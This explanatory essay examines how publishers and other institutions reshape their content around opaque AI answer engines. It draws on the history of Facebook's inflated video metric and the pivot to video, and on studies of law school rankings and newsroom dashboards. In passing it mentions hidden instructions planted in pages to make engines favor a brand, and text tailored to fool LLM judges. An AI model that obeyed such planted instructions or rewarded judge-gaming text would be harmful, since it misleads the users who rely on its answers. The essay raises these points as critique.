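# How institutions reshape themselves around AI systems they cannot inspect

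## Depending on a system one cannot inspect

Many institutions reach the people they serve through a system that another company runs. Newspapers, shops, universities and government agencies have long worked to appear in Google's search results, and in the 2010s publishers rebuilt newsrooms around Facebook's feed and its video figures, some of which were wrong. The same institutions now also depend on answer engines, which are AI assistants and search features, such as ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews, that reply in prose, often drawing on web pages and citing some of them. The companies that run these engines disclose little about how a page gets into an answer, and the figures they release are partial. Institutions still act on those figures by commissioning different articles and moving staff and money, and the pages they publish become material for later answers and models.

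On December 1, 2026, Google's free Search Console tool began showing site owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and from AI Mode, Google's conversational search (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). An earlier version of the reports, announced in June, covered impressions (how often a site's links appeared in AI features) but not clicks (Google, 2026, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*). For six months, a news publisher with access could see how often its links appeared, but couldn't see in the same report whether anyone had clicked them.

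Wilson-Beales (2026), an adviser to publishers, explained on the same day in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* how to use the new numbers in editorial decisions. An editor who follows the advice takes the stories with the most AI impressions in Discover, Google's mobile feed, and compares each story's click-through rate in AI features (the share of impressions that led to a click) with its overall rate in Discover. The editor then looks for what the stories with the widest gaps share, such as a topic, a format or a headline that gives too much away. Google distributes the stories, counts the clicks and decides what counts as an AI feature. A low rate may mean that an AI summary satisfied the reader, or that Google attached summaries to stories few people would have opened, so an editor who responds by making headlines vaguer is guessing at the cause. An AI Overview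 can also contain Top Stories, a row of news headlines, and Google does not state in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. The editor also cannot learn how many readers the AI features took away.

### Dependence, opacity and proxies

A *dependent institution* is an organization that gets much of its audience, income or standing through a system another party controls. An example is a museum that sells most of its tickets to people who found it through an AI assistant. Frequent mentions by ChatGPT don't make a museum dependent if it relies mainly on school visits.

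OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Far more people see AI answers in ordinary search. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put AI Overviews above 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode above one billion. These totals overlap, and weekly and monthly counts are not comparable. They also measure how many people use the engines, not how much any institution depends on them. On the typical site that Wilson-Beales checked, AI features brought a noticeable minority of the clicks from Google Search, while most came from elsewhere on the results page. As far as clicks can show, such a publisher depends heavily on Google but, so far, only partly on its AI answers.

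An *opaque system* is one whose selection rules outsiders cannot inspect, only infer from its outputs and reports. Suppose a university asks an AI assistant to recommend nursing courses, and the assistant names a rival first. Staff can keep rewording the question, but they cannot look up why the rival came first.

When an institution cares about something that is hard to count, it usually counts something related, called a *proxy metric*. For example, a public health agency that wants people to follow sound advice can instead count how often AI answers cite its pages.

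*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. For example, a publisher whose AI impressions have roughly tracked its readership might set a target for impressions. Editors might then split one good explainer into ten thin pages, each matching a likely question. Impressions would rise while readership stayed the same, and management could no longer use one to gauge the other. A gap between the two doesn't prove that this has happened, though. Wilson-Beales found that AI impressions in Search had risen on every site in the sample while click-through rates had fallen on most, but Google could produce that pattern by showing AI features more often, even if publishers changed nothing.

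### How an answer engine picks its sources

Most answer engines follow a similar sequence, which AI researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes it formally, and *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) describes it for marketers. GEO, or generative engine optimization, is the practice of changing content or its surroundings so that answer engines retrieve, cite or name it.

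The engine must be able to reach a page before it can use it in an answer. Google includes a page in its AI features only if the page is in its search index and can appear there with a text snippet. OpenAI includes a site in ChatGPT's search summaries only if the site does not block its crawler, OAI-SearchBot. These are the most open rules in the process, since an institution can read them, check its own settings and look for the crawlers in its server logs.

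When somebody asks a question, the engine either searches the web or answers from what the model absorbed in training. Answers without a search are common. In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of repetitions, although the researchers used a small set of Swiss queries and the share elsewhere could be quite different. On Google, the comparable question is whether an AI Overview appears. Another team found one on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. An outsider can type a prompt and see whether sources come back, but cannot know how often the engine searched when real users asked.

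When an engine does search, it seldom uses the user's own words. The model writes one or more queries of its own, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Rijo reports that Tomek Rudzki of Peec AI, a firm that tracks brands in AI answers, counted 2.1 queries per prompt for ChatGPT and 6.8 for Grok. The consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations and found that in 21 of them, the first search named a brand the user had never typed. Brands named in the queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands that ChatGPT retrieved without having named them. The sample is tiny, and famous brands would probably appear more often in both queries and answers anyway. But if the pattern holds, part of the selection happens when the model writes its queries, before the engine fetches any pages.

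Microsoft offers the best official view of this step. Its *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes a dashboard for Bing and Copilot that shows site owners a sample of "grounding queries", the phrases the system used to retrieve pages it then cited. In March 2026, Microsoft began linking each phrase to the pages cited, according to PPC Land (2026). Google is adding groups of queries and a site's share of AI impressions to its own reports, according to Schwartz (2026) in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. Microsoft's sample does not show site owners the searches in which their site was not cited.

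In the retrieval step, the queries return a set of candidate pages. A ranking step then picks passages for the model, which can only work with a limited amount of text. Google finds candidates with its ordinary search ranking, so a site's place in the normal results gives some hint of its chances. Martinez notes that content creators otherwise generally see neither the full set of candidates nor the ranking scores. If an engine passes five pages to the model, the owner of the sixth-ranked page cannot tell whether it narrowly missed the cut or was never found.

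In the last stage, the model writes an answer from the passages it has received and attaches sources to some of the claims. Outsiders can see more of this stage than of any other because they can read the answer, but citations are an unreliable guide to which pages influenced it. An engine may cite a page that contributed nothing, or use a page's wording without linking to it. Few retrieved pages are cited. In Mohanadasan's data, ChatGPT cited 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it had retrieved. Engines also differ in how many sources they cite. Across 126 million US prompts, the analytics company Semrush counted 15.4 sources per ChatGPT response and 3.3 per Gemini response. The institution can see what the reader does next only if the reader clicks.

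Commercial trackers try to fill these gaps by running fixed lists of prompts through the engines and logging which brands come up. Whoever writes the list has to guess what people ask. The trackers sell the result as "visibility", meaning how often and how prominently a source or brand appears in answers. Martinez finds that researchers use the term for at least nine different quantities, from a mention of a brand to a purchase, and one can rise without the next rising.

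A short identity in the survey makes the difficulty exact. For any one source,

Pr(cited) = Pr(engine searches) × Pr(source retrieved, given a search) × Pr(source cited, given retrieval).

The Swiss figure puts the first term, the share of cases in which the engine searches, at 0.422. If the engine retrieves a charity's page in 10% of searches and cites it in half of those cases, the charity appears as a source in about 2.1% of answers, although a consultant could truthfully report a 50% citation rate. If the engine then searches in only 30% of cases, the charity's citations drop by more than a quarter, even though its page, its rivals and the ranking rule have not changed. The charity cannot tell from a falling line on a dashboard which term moved, and it may well rewrite a page that had nothing wrong with it.

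### From dependence to changed data

The concern is that an institution that depends on an answer engine will change itself to suit a selection rule it cannot see. It would guess the rule, or settle on a proxy such as the number of citations. Managers would then set a target, hire a GEO specialist, or move money from investigations to explainers. These changes would alter the institution's content, and therefore the data AI systems draw on.

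Any of these links can fail. Managers sometimes buy dashboards and ignore them. A new job title may not change the articles. A newsroom may cut reporting because advertising fell, not because of the engine, and present the cut as an AI strategy. An engine's operator may filter out pages written for the engine. A survey of editors who worry about AI search is therefore evidence about the first link but little evidence about the others. A study that finds web pages growing more alike is evidence about the last link, but it doesn't show why anyone wrote them that way.

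Changed content can return to AI systems by four routes at very different speeds, with retrieval the fastest. Microsoft recommends IndexNow, a service that sites use to notify search engines whenever they add, update or remove a page. An edit can therefore affect answers without anyone retraining a model, and a correction can do so just as quickly.

Pretraining is slower, and its effects are harder to undo. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Each page in such a collection has a small, diffuse influence on the resulting model, and that influence remains even if someone later corrects the page.

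User feedback reflects content less directly. Developers can use clicks, ratings and follow-up questions to adjust rankings or tune models. If institutions have learned to write pages that attract clicks, the clicks depend on that skill as well as on what readers needed.

The fourth route is evaluation, the testing that developers and researchers use to decide whether a system is good. Much of it now relies on LLM judges, language models that score or rank texts, people or other models. Text tailored to such a judge can raise a score without being better. Martinez also warns of circularity, which is worst when the same model rewrites the page, writes the answer and assigns the score.

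### Improvement, optimization and deception

Whether this does harm depends on the kind of change institutions make, and discussions of GEO often fail to distinguish three kinds. Honest improvement makes a page more useful to its readers. Optimizing for the score raises the page's score whether or not readers benefit. Deception gives the engine or the reader something false, such as an invented statistic, a fake review or a hidden instruction to favor a brand.

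Martinez proposes four tests for separating acceptable optimization from manipulation. The facts and qualifications must remain true after the rewrite. Readers must be able to verify the statistics, reviews and references. The page must inform people and contain no concealed commands to the model. The author must disclose a commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. These are good tests for deception, and an auditor with enough time could apply most of them to a published page. They do not distinguish improving a page from optimizing it for the score, because a page can pass all four and still exist only to collect citations.

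Suppliers' advice shows how closely optimizing for an AI system can resemble good editing. Microsoft suggests that publishers use the citation data in its dashboard to guide changes to their pages, such as clear headings, tables, question-and-answer sections, more evidence and regular updates. Most editors would call that decent practice. In describing the same dashboard to marketers, Microsoft's advertising arm writes that the grounding queries turn it "into an optimization tool".

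Suppose two medical charities each add a table of drug doses to a page. One does so because callers to its helpline kept asking about doses, the other because "dose" kept appearing among its grounding queries. The tables may be identical and equally useful, so no audit of the pages would reveal the different motives. The difference becomes visible later, when the score and readers' interests diverge, as they might over a long investigation that answers no common question or a warning about a rare side effect that hardly anyone searches for. The first charity still has a reason to publish the warning. An outsider who wanted to tell the charities apart in advance would need inside evidence about the targets managers set and the work staff dropped to meet them.

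## The documentary record: publishers and Facebook video

Between 2015 and 2018, many online publishers laid off writers and hired video producers, mostly to make short videos for Facebook. Journalists called this the "pivot to video". It is unusually well documented. Publishers announced their layoffs and gave reasons for them, measurement firms counted audiences before and after, and a lawsuit brought some of Facebook's internal messages into public court files. The documents show that Facebook inflated a video statistic, but they give much weaker support to the account that spread afterwards, in which journalists lost their jobs because publishers believed that statistic.

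### How the average went wrong

In May 2014, Facebook introduced a figure called Average Duration of Video Viewed to show customers how their videos were doing. It defined the figure as the total time people spent watching a video divided by the number of people who had played it. Videos in Facebook's feed start automatically, so someone who scrolled past a video counted as having played it. Facebook separately counted "views", which had to last at least three seconds. In September 2016, Facebook admitted that it had been dividing the total watch time by views instead of plays.

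Let P be the number of plays, V the number of views of three seconds or more, and T the total watch time, including the seconds contributed by people who left early. Then

true average = T / P

reported average = T / V

inflation = (T / V) ÷ (T / P) − 1 = P / V − 1.

The size of the error depends only on the share of plays that reached three seconds, because the watch time cancels out. Suppose a video has 1,000 plays, of which 400 count as views, and a total watch time of 4,000 seconds. The true average is 4 seconds, but Facebook would have reported 10 seconds, which is 150% too high.

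The formula can also be reversed to give the share of plays that reached three seconds, which is 1 / (1 + inflation), so any estimate of the inflation also implies how many people scrolled past. Facebook told the ad-buying agency Publicis Media that the inflation was probably between 60% and 80%, according to a memo described in *Why Facebook's Ad Buyers Are Not Happy Right Now* (Toh, 2016). Advertisers who sued the company put it at 150% to 900% in their *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2018). They also cited two cases that they said Facebook had presented internally as typical. In one, the dashboard showed an average of 17.5 seconds when the true average was 2.0, and in the other it showed 17.3 seconds when the true average was 2.4.

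| Inflation | Implied share of plays reaching three seconds | Origin of the inflation figure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | Facebook, to Publicis |
| 80% | 56% | Facebook, to Publicis |
| 150% | 40% | Advertisers' complaint |
| 621% | 14% | Internal case cited in the complaint |
| 775% | 11% | Internal case cited in the complaint |
| 900% | 10% | Advertisers' complaint |

More than half of all plays lasted three seconds according to Facebook's figures, but according to the advertisers' figures, at most four in ten did, and sometimes only one in ten.

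Some observers thought the error was minor. Scott Klein, then an editor at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thought it was defensible to leave out views shorter than three seconds. Netimperative reported that Andrew Montalenti of the analytics company Parse.ly called the error an honest mistake and said such short views were accidental anyway. But Facebook dropped these viewers only from the count and kept their seconds in the total watch time. The advertisers' complaint gives an example in which four people watch a video for 1, 2, 4 and 9 seconds. The average is 4 seconds for all four and 6.5 for the two who stayed past three seconds. Facebook's method gives 8, which is too high on either definition.

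For an editor, the error was worse than a uniform exaggeration because it favored videos that most people skipped. Suppose 1,000 people each watch a video for 5 seconds. The dashboard correctly reports an average of 5 seconds. Now suppose 900 people leave another video after one second and 100 people watch it for 20 seconds. The true average is 2.9 seconds, but the dashboard reports 29. An editor who relied on the dashboard would commission more videos like the second. Publishers received the faulty number, and many used such data to help decide what to post, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Jackson, writing for a media-development center.

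The damage was limited because publishers had other figures to go by and the average was useful mainly for comparing one video with another. Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) explained that Facebook's more detailed statistics used either plays or views and were clearly labeled. The average could not be used to determine whether a publisher's readers preferred videos to articles, which was the question behind the layoffs.

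### What Facebook admitted and what advertisers alleged

Facebook noted the error in its advertising help center in August 2016, and the Wall Street Journal made it widely known on September 22. The next day David Fischer, a Facebook vice president, apologized in a public post. He wrote that the company had found the mistake about a month earlier and fixed it at once, and that it had affected neither billing nor the number of views Facebook reported.

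Facebook admitted more errors later that year, which Ingram (2016) lists in *Here's Why Facebook's Repeated Measurement Mistakes Matter*. In November the company said that a bug had overstated some weekly and monthly totals for a page's unpaid reach by as much as 55%. It had also miscounted how many videos played to the end and overstated the time people spent on Instant Articles, the fast-loading pages it was urging publishers to adopt. In December it reported errors in its counts of reactions to live video and of engagement with links. Mark Frankel, head of social media at BBC News, told Digiday (*Facebook's metrics blunder causes publishers to fret, too*) that decisions about budgets, content and the deployment of teams could change if the BBC could not trust these measures. His remark is rare direct evidence that a newsroom tied its staffing to Facebook's numbers, though it concerns the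 November errors, not average viewing time.

A group of small advertisers sued in October 2016. Two years later, after their lawyers had reviewed about 80,000 pages of Facebook's internal records, they added a fraud claim. They alleged that a Facebook engineer had described the mismatch in a message in July 2015, more than a year before the disclosure. They also alleged that a manager who returned to advertisers' complaints in June 2016 wrote that "there was no progress on the task for a year", and that the company then planned to quietly replace the metric under a new name to "obfuscate the fact that we screwed up the math".

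Press reports, including *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics* (Meyer, 2018), commonly dated Facebook's knowledge of the error to January 2015. The complaint alleges that Facebook discovered a separate fault that January, which had overstated the same metrics by 40%, and that it corrected this fault gradually so that advertisers would not notice. The earliest message the advertisers quote about the error that became famous is the one from July. Facebook denied hiding anything and said it had told customers when it discovered the error. The quoted messages are probably genuine, since they come from records produced in the case, but the advertisers' lawyers selected them.

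No court decided who was right. The judge dismissed the claim for unjust enrichment and let the others proceed without ruling on their merits. The two sides agreed to settle in June 2019. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2019), Facebook paid $40 million and denied all wrongdoing, and the parties agreed that nobody could treat the deal as evidence of fault. The judge gave final approval in June 2020, according to *LLE One, LLC v. Facebook*, a case history by Cohen Milstein, one of the advertisers' law firms. After lawyers' fees and costs, the money went to US customers who had bought video ads on Facebook between February 2015 and September 2016, in proportion to their spending. Many people pointed out that the laid-off journalists got nothing, as Nieman Lab (2019), a Harvard publication about journalism, noted.

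### What four publishers cut, gained and lost

Mashable, a technology and culture site, laid off editorial staff in the spring of 2016 to concentrate on video. The best-known cuts came in 2017, when Vocativ, MTV News and Fox Sports each dismissed writers in June and Mic, a news site for people in their twenties and thirties, followed in August. MTV News did not disclose how many people it let go. The others laid off at least 20 each, according to Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing. The researchers Robyn Caplan and danah boyd have linked this kind of similarity among newsrooms to their shared dependence on Facebook.

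Digiday's *Side effect of the pivot to video* (2017) cites figures from the measurement firm comScore showing that the websites of publishers that pivoted that summer lost at least 60% of their visitors in a year. Vocativ and Fox Sports had some of the steepest declines. Vocativ had 4 million visitors in August 2016 and 175,000 in July 2017, and a month later comScore could no longer detect it. Mic fell from 17.5 million to 6.6 million. No figure is available for MTV News because measurement firms could not separate its pages from the rest of mtv.com.

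On Facebook, however, people interacted with posts from Vocativ and Fox Sports about as often after the layoffs as before, and some of the publishers gained video views. Digiday reported in *Snark aside, Mic sees signs of progress in its pivot to video* that Mic's videos drew 3.5 billion Facebook views in a year, up from 792 million the year before.

Mic's managers regarded the loss of site visitors as a consequence of their plan. Jonathan Carson, the company's president, said that comScore counted only about a tenth of Mic's real audience and that Mic had halved the number of text posts meant to draw readers to its site, according to WARC, a marketing research service. Carson had reason to play down bad numbers, but a publisher that does less to draw readers to its site will lose visitors there, whether or not they like its videos. The fall does show that Mic exchanged an audience on its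 own site, where it could sell advertising, for one on Facebook, where earning money was much harder, according to Digiday.

Digiday also warned that the pivots might not have caused the lost traffic, since most of these publishers were struggling before they fired anyone. As a rough comparison, Vox Media and BuzzFeed expanded their video teams while keeping their writers, and both had steady traffic over the year. Cutting writers may therefore have done more harm than adding video. But Vox Media and BuzzFeed could afford to do both, and healthier companies would probably have kept more of their readers anyway.

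### Mic, Upworthy and the feed change of 2018

Mic had rearranged itself for other companies' systems before. By 2015 it was reaching 30 million people a month, and more than 70% of them came from Facebook, according to Digiday's *Pivoting to nowhere* (2018). Writers worked from headline and article templates that had done well in the past. Then Facebook changed its feed to penalize clickbait, visits fell, and Mic turned to Google. By 2017, articles written to rank in search made up over 90% of its daily output, a former staff member said. According to the same account, most of the people Mic laid off that August worked on search. The Los Angeles Times' *Video-centric news outlet Mic lays off most of its staff* describes them as mostly news and editorial staff. Both descriptions can be true if most of what the newsroom wrote was for search.

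In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, warned that pages might see "their reach, video watch time and referral traffic decrease", as Nieman Lab (2018) reported. Between December 2017 and October 2018, Mic's monthly video views on Facebook fell by more than 90%. Digiday attributes the drop partly to the January change and partly to Facebook's new preference for longer videos, but the public figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

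Mic then made a longer program, *Mic Dispatch*, for Facebook's video section. Facebook reportedly paid $5 million for a year's worth. More than three dozen people worked on it while Mic had a freeze on hiring writers. The show attracted around 100,000 viewers an episode, a staff member said, but Facebook wanted closer to 500,000 and did not renew it. Mic had raised $60 million from investors. In November 2018, it laid off most of its staff and sold what remained to Bustle, another online publisher, reportedly for less than $5 million.

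One of those investors, Jeremy Liew, blamed Facebook's feed for both the rise and the fall. *Mic shuts down, a victim of management hubris* (2018), from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), divides the blame. Facebook shared little information or revenue, but Mic's managers chose to bet on it while paying an estimated $200,000 a month in rent at the World Trade Center, and investors who put in $60 million expected a large payoff. The managers also had a warning from Upworthy, a site famous for viral posts. Upworthy had relied heavily on YouTube videos, and its traffic dropped by 25% when Facebook stopped featuring them prominently, according to CJR's *The secret cost of pivoting to video* (2017). It laid off staff and sold itself in 2017. Both accounts of its decline attribute the damage to a change in what the feed showed, and the inflated average plays no part in either.

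Other publishers cut jobs in the months after the January announcement. Vox Media laid off about 50 people in February, about 5% of its staff, including people who made videos for social platforms. LittleThings, a lifestyle publisher, closed, and The Outline, a digital magazine, dismissed six people that summer. The timing is consistent with the feed change causing the cuts, and Facebook had predicted that traffic would fall. But in a memo to staff, Vox Media's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, blamed only "industry changes over the past few months", which Nieman Lab interpreted as a reference to Facebook.

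### Did the wrong number cause the pivots?

The dates don't fit the popular account well. Facebook disclosed the error in September 2016. Vocativ, MTV News and Fox Sports made their cuts nine months later, and Mic eleven months later. By then, anyone in the business could have known that the old average was wrong. Business Insider's *Publishers are fired up at Facebook and blaming the company for layoffs* makes the dates seem to fit better by placing the shifts at Mic, Fox and Bleacher Report, a sports site, between February and July 2016, before the disclosure. But Digiday's reports from the time put the layoffs at all three in 2017, and the Business Insider article also gives 2017 for Mic a few lines later.

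Going by the dates, Facebook's incorrect average could still have contributed to the layoffs. Mashable made its cuts before Facebook corrected the average. At about the same time, according to Nieman Lab, Mic's chief executive, Chris Altchek, expected video to make up more than half of the site's content by the middle of 2016. A company can choose a strategy based on bad data and lay people off because of it a year later. But blaming the average for the later layoffs assumes that the correction gave managers no reason to reconsider, which would itself need explaining.

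Advertising gave publishers a reason to favor video. An ad buyer told Digiday that advertisers paid the largest online publishers $2 to $6 for every thousand showings of an ordinary display ad and $12 to $20 for a video ad. At the middle of each range, a publisher that switched from display to video ads could lose three-quarters of its ad showings and earn as much as before. Investors also pushed publishers toward video. They would soon ask anyone seeking venture capital for a media company about "social video", according to Talking Points Memo's *Layoffs At Vox*, a publisher's own account.

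Facebook added two incentives that had nothing to do with average viewing time. It paid for live video, with as many as 140 contracts worth $50 million in total, according to a document described in *Facebook Is Paying Millions to News Outlets and Celebrities* (Ingram, 2016). Its feed also gave video an advantage. A manager of content creators told Fortune (2015) that for pages with more than a million fans, a video post reached 35% of those fans on average, a photo 14% and a text update 4%. If this one person's estimate was roughly right, a publisher that ignored Facebook's dashboard and tried a few videos would have seen its reach jump.

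After the payments stopped, the Columbia Journalism Review counted live videos from 17 of the publishers that Facebook had paid and found that the number had fallen by more than half, as recounted in Global Journalist's radio program *Did Facebook's "pivoted to video" cause publishers to face plant?* (2020). Some of the fall might have happened anyway as the novelty wore off. But no comparable drop followed the correction of the average, and the best-known pivots came later.

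Publishers also had accurate figures that gave them reason to doubt the demand for video. In June 2016, before Facebook's disclosure, *The Future of Online News Video*, from Oxford's Reuters Institute, reported that 6.5% of pages across 30 news sites contained video, but visitors spent only 2.5% of their time on those pages. The institute concluded that platforms, technology and publishers were driving the growth of online news video more than consumers were. Yet 79% of the news executives and editors it had surveyed at the start of that year planned to invest more in video. Some may have reasoned that visitors to a news site differ from people scrolling through Facebook, where viewing really was growing fast. Emily Bell, a journalism professor, attributed the pivots to either desperation or a failure to understand what audiences wanted, regardless of any pressure from Facebook.

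Evidence from the advertising side is thinner. Facebook's assurance about billing shows only that it charged the agreed price for each advertisement. It does not address the advertisers' allegation that a flattering statistic led them to buy more. Jason Stein, who ran a social marketing agency, said the error had "zero impact on spend". But he spoke for one agency, and an agency that has put its clients' money into Facebook video has little interest in calling that a mistake. LLE One, the marketing firm that led the suit, said in the complaint that it had relied on the inflated figures and bought more video advertising than it otherwise would have. Yet it also said that it had kept buying Facebook video advertising since the disclosure and intended to continue. It may have bought less, or paid less, than before.

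Those who blame Facebook can fairly reply to the argument from dates that the company had promised much more than one average. Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab argued in 2018 that Facebook's executives had promoted video at news industry events, and that publishers believed the company's data was better than their own and showed a huge audience they could make money from. Owen also cautioned, as Truthdig's *Lawsuit* noted, that nobody may ever know exactly how the faulty data affected hiring and firing. The correction in September 2016 left most of Facebook's promise intact. The company still reported billions of views a day, and publishers still hoped it would share advertising revenue with them, as YouTube did. A year after the correction, Mic's publisher, Cory Haik, was "bullish" and took the site's success with Facebook video as a sign that its audience wanted video news.

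This reply explains the 2017 layoffs better than the inflated average does. It also changes the accusation, because no one has shown that Mic's 3.5 billion views were miscounted. Facebook openly defined a view as three seconds of an autoplaying video, and Mic treated the total as a measure of how much people wanted its journalism. That total misled Mic about demand at least as badly as a miscount could have. Facebook controlled the feed that produced the views, and after January 2018 the views disappeared. On this account, correcting the average in 2014 would have spared publishers some embarrassment and perhaps a few bad videos, but it probably would not have prevented the pivot to video.

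That "probably" is hard to remove with documents. They establish the order of events and the reasons people gave in public, such as Altchek's statement that the layoffs would help make Mic "the leader in visual journalism". They cannot show what Altchek would have done if the dashboard had shown 2 seconds instead of 17.5. Facebook used the same wrong formula for everyone and corrected it for everyone at nearly the same time, so there is no comparison group of publishers that had good numbers throughout. The two sides in the lawsuit and third parties produced nearly 500,000 pages of documents, but the case was about what Facebook knew and what advertisers bought, and neither side needed to learn why a newsroom had dismissed its writers. Any budget memos that would explain this belonged to publishers, several of which have since closed or changed hands.

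## Interviews, fieldwork and surveys inside organizations

Researchers who interview staff and sit in on their meetings can ask managers why they moved money or people. Sociologists did this at law schools and in newsrooms in the 2000s and 2010s, before answer engines existed, and their work explains how organizations come to use an outside number in budgets, job descriptions and daily judgment. The evidence on AI search comes mostly from surveys of what executives expect and intend.

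### Why dependent organizations grow alike

*Institutional isomorphism* is the tendency of organizations facing the same pressures to become alike. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out the theory in 1983 in *The iron cage revisited*. The paper starts from the paradox that managers who act rationally make their organizations more similar as they try to change them, and it attributes this to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from other organizations that an organization depends on. Mimetic pressure arises when managers don't know what works and copy an organization that seems to be succeeding. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

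Caplan and boyd (2018), in *Isomorphism through algorithms*, applied the theory to newsrooms that depended on Facebook. Their main example of coercion is Upworthy, the viral site, which lost 46% of its visits from Facebook in two months. Eli Pariser, who ran it, then changed how the company measured success, moving toward what Pariser called "Facebook's focus on engaged time". Facebook controlled those visits but hadn't ordered the change.

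Caplan and boyd connect the loss with a change Facebook made to its feed in August 2014, but the two press articles they cite are from February and May of that year. If Facebook caused the loss, it must have done so through an earlier change. According to the headline of the May article, Upworthy blamed itself.

Caplan and boyd's example of imitation is a 2014 internal report in which the New York Times held up BuzzFeed, ESPN and Quartz as organizations that had adapted well. Tribune Publishing, an old newspaper company, went further and renamed itself "tronc", a technology company that promised to use machine learning to serve its readers. Such copying can reassure investors and staff even if it does nothing for the journalism. Their example of normative change is the pressure on journalists to learn to code, read audience data and become skilled at social media. They concede that nobody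 knows how much of this is due to Facebook, and journalism schools were already teaching digital skills in the 1990s.

Caplan and boyd worked from theory and press reports and did no fieldwork. They mostly discuss companies that adapted. They note that others responded less, but leave the reasons to later research. Their article shows that the theory fits some well-known cases, but it can't show how common such cases were.

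### Law schools and their ranking

Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland studied the pressure that the annual U.S. News & World Report ranking puts on American law schools. They interviewed well over a hundred law school administrators and professors, visited schools and examined ranking data. They found that people change their behavior because someone is measuring it, which they called *reactivity*.

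*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a law school's rank came from a survey of its reputation, and many of the lawyers and professors who filled it in knew little about most schools beyond their earlier ranks. A low rank could therefore help to produce the next low rank. The second is commensuration, which means converting different qualities into amounts of one thing. A school that trained local lawyers cheaply had once been hard to compare with a school that trained future judges, but the ranking could put one forty places below the other.

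Deans gave more scholarship money to applicants with high test scores and less to applicants who needed it, because the ranking counted the median score. The ranking also changed the work of careers staff, who spent hours tracing graduates to record whether they were employed and had less time to advise students who were still looking for work. Some schools gamed the rules by steering weaker applicants into part-time programs, whose test scores the magazine did not then count.

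Organizations often deal with outside demands by *buffering*, which means satisfying the demand on paper while protecting the daily work from it. A law school could have appointed someone to fill in the magazine's forms and carried on as before. Sauder and Espeland, in *The discipline of rankings* (2009), asked why law schools had failed to do this, and drew on two ideas from the philosopher Michel Foucault, surveillance and normalization. The ranking put schools under surveillance by exposing them to constant comparison by applicants, employers and their own universities. It normalized them by defining what a good school looked like, so that any difference from the model became a shortcoming. Staff then began to police themselves. Many despised the ranking, but they were anxious about falling and proud of rising, and trying to outwit it kept their attention on it.

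Law school deans publicly criticized the ranking but still managed their schools with it in mind. When Yale, Harvard and several dozen other law schools stopped supplying data in 2022 and 2023, the magazine ranked them anyway, using public information. But it also changed its formula, which suggests that dependent institutions have some influence when enough of the prominent ones act together.

Interviews can exaggerate a ranking's influence, since deans can conveniently blame it for unpopular decisions. Business schools gave Sauder and Espeland a useful comparison because several publications rank them by different methods. A business school that does badly in one ranking can advertise another, and they found that rankings had less influence there.

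### One dashboard, different newsrooms

Audience numbers affect a newsroom's budget most directly through advertising. News sites that depended on advertising earned money according to how many people visited each month, so traffic became central to their editors' work (LSE, 2015). Software companies then sold those editors dashboards that tracked clicks, shares and reading time.

For *The Traffic Factories* (2015), the sociologist Caitlin Petre divided about a year between Chartbeat, a leading supplier of newsroom dashboards, and two of its customers, Gawker Media and the New York Times. Petre observed meetings and conducted dozens of interviews.

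At Chartbeat, Petre found that designers built the dashboard to arouse feelings such as excitement and reassurance as well as to inform. They designed it to convey deference to journalists' judgment, make low traffic less discouraging and give newsrooms occasions to celebrate. A journalist might therefore keep looking at a number even if it was no longer useful or never had been.

Gawker Media and the New York Times used the product very differently. Gawker prominently displayed rankings of stories and writers by traffic, which affected how people saw their own worth. Petre found that such rankings can outweigh other ways of judging work. Yet many Gawker writers did not feel that the numbers limited their editorial freedom, and some found them comforting after abuse from commenters. At the Times, editors had access to the data, but most reporters did not. Editors who used it did so mainly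 to support decisions they had already made.

The restriction at the Times had side effects, even though it looks like successful buffering. Managers disclosed selected figures when it suited them, and reporters obtained others through what Petre called a "black market for data". By keeping the numbers from reporters, the Times gave more power to whoever could see them. Petre also found that a newsroom built around metrics can be as difficult to change as an old-fashioned one.

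In *Metrics at Work* (2020), the sociologist Angèle Christin drew on four years of fieldwork and more than a hundred interviews to compare two news websites, one in New York and one in Paris, that used the same Chartbeat software. Christin found that editors in New York made important decisions with the metrics, while staff writers paid them little attention. In Paris, editors were torn about the metrics and writers fixated on them.

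Christin explains the difference by how each newsroom divided its work and how it imagined its readers. The New York site had a clear hierarchy in which editors were responsible for traffic. Writers there tended to see the online audience as a commodity, sold in segments to advertisers, so they didn't treat low traffic as a judgment on their journalism. The Paris site had a looser structure, and its journalists saw readers both as a market and as a public of citizens, so few clicks on a story could mean to them that they had failed to reach the public.

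A reviewer in the Sydney Review of Books took these findings as a challenge to predictions that technology would make journalism uniform. They do count against the simple claim that installing a dashboard determines what a newsroom does. But both newsrooms had bought the same product, and both had people watching it all day. A researcher who counted only software contracts and job titles would have concluded that the newsrooms were growing alike and missed the divergence observed inside them. The study also can't establish how much of the difference is due to the two countries and how much to the two particular companies.

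A survey records only what people say, which can differ from the pressure they feel. In an earlier article, written for Nieman Lab in 2014, Christin reported that many publications were introducing bonuses tied to traffic, and that journalists would say one thing about chasing clicks while feeling pressure to do another.

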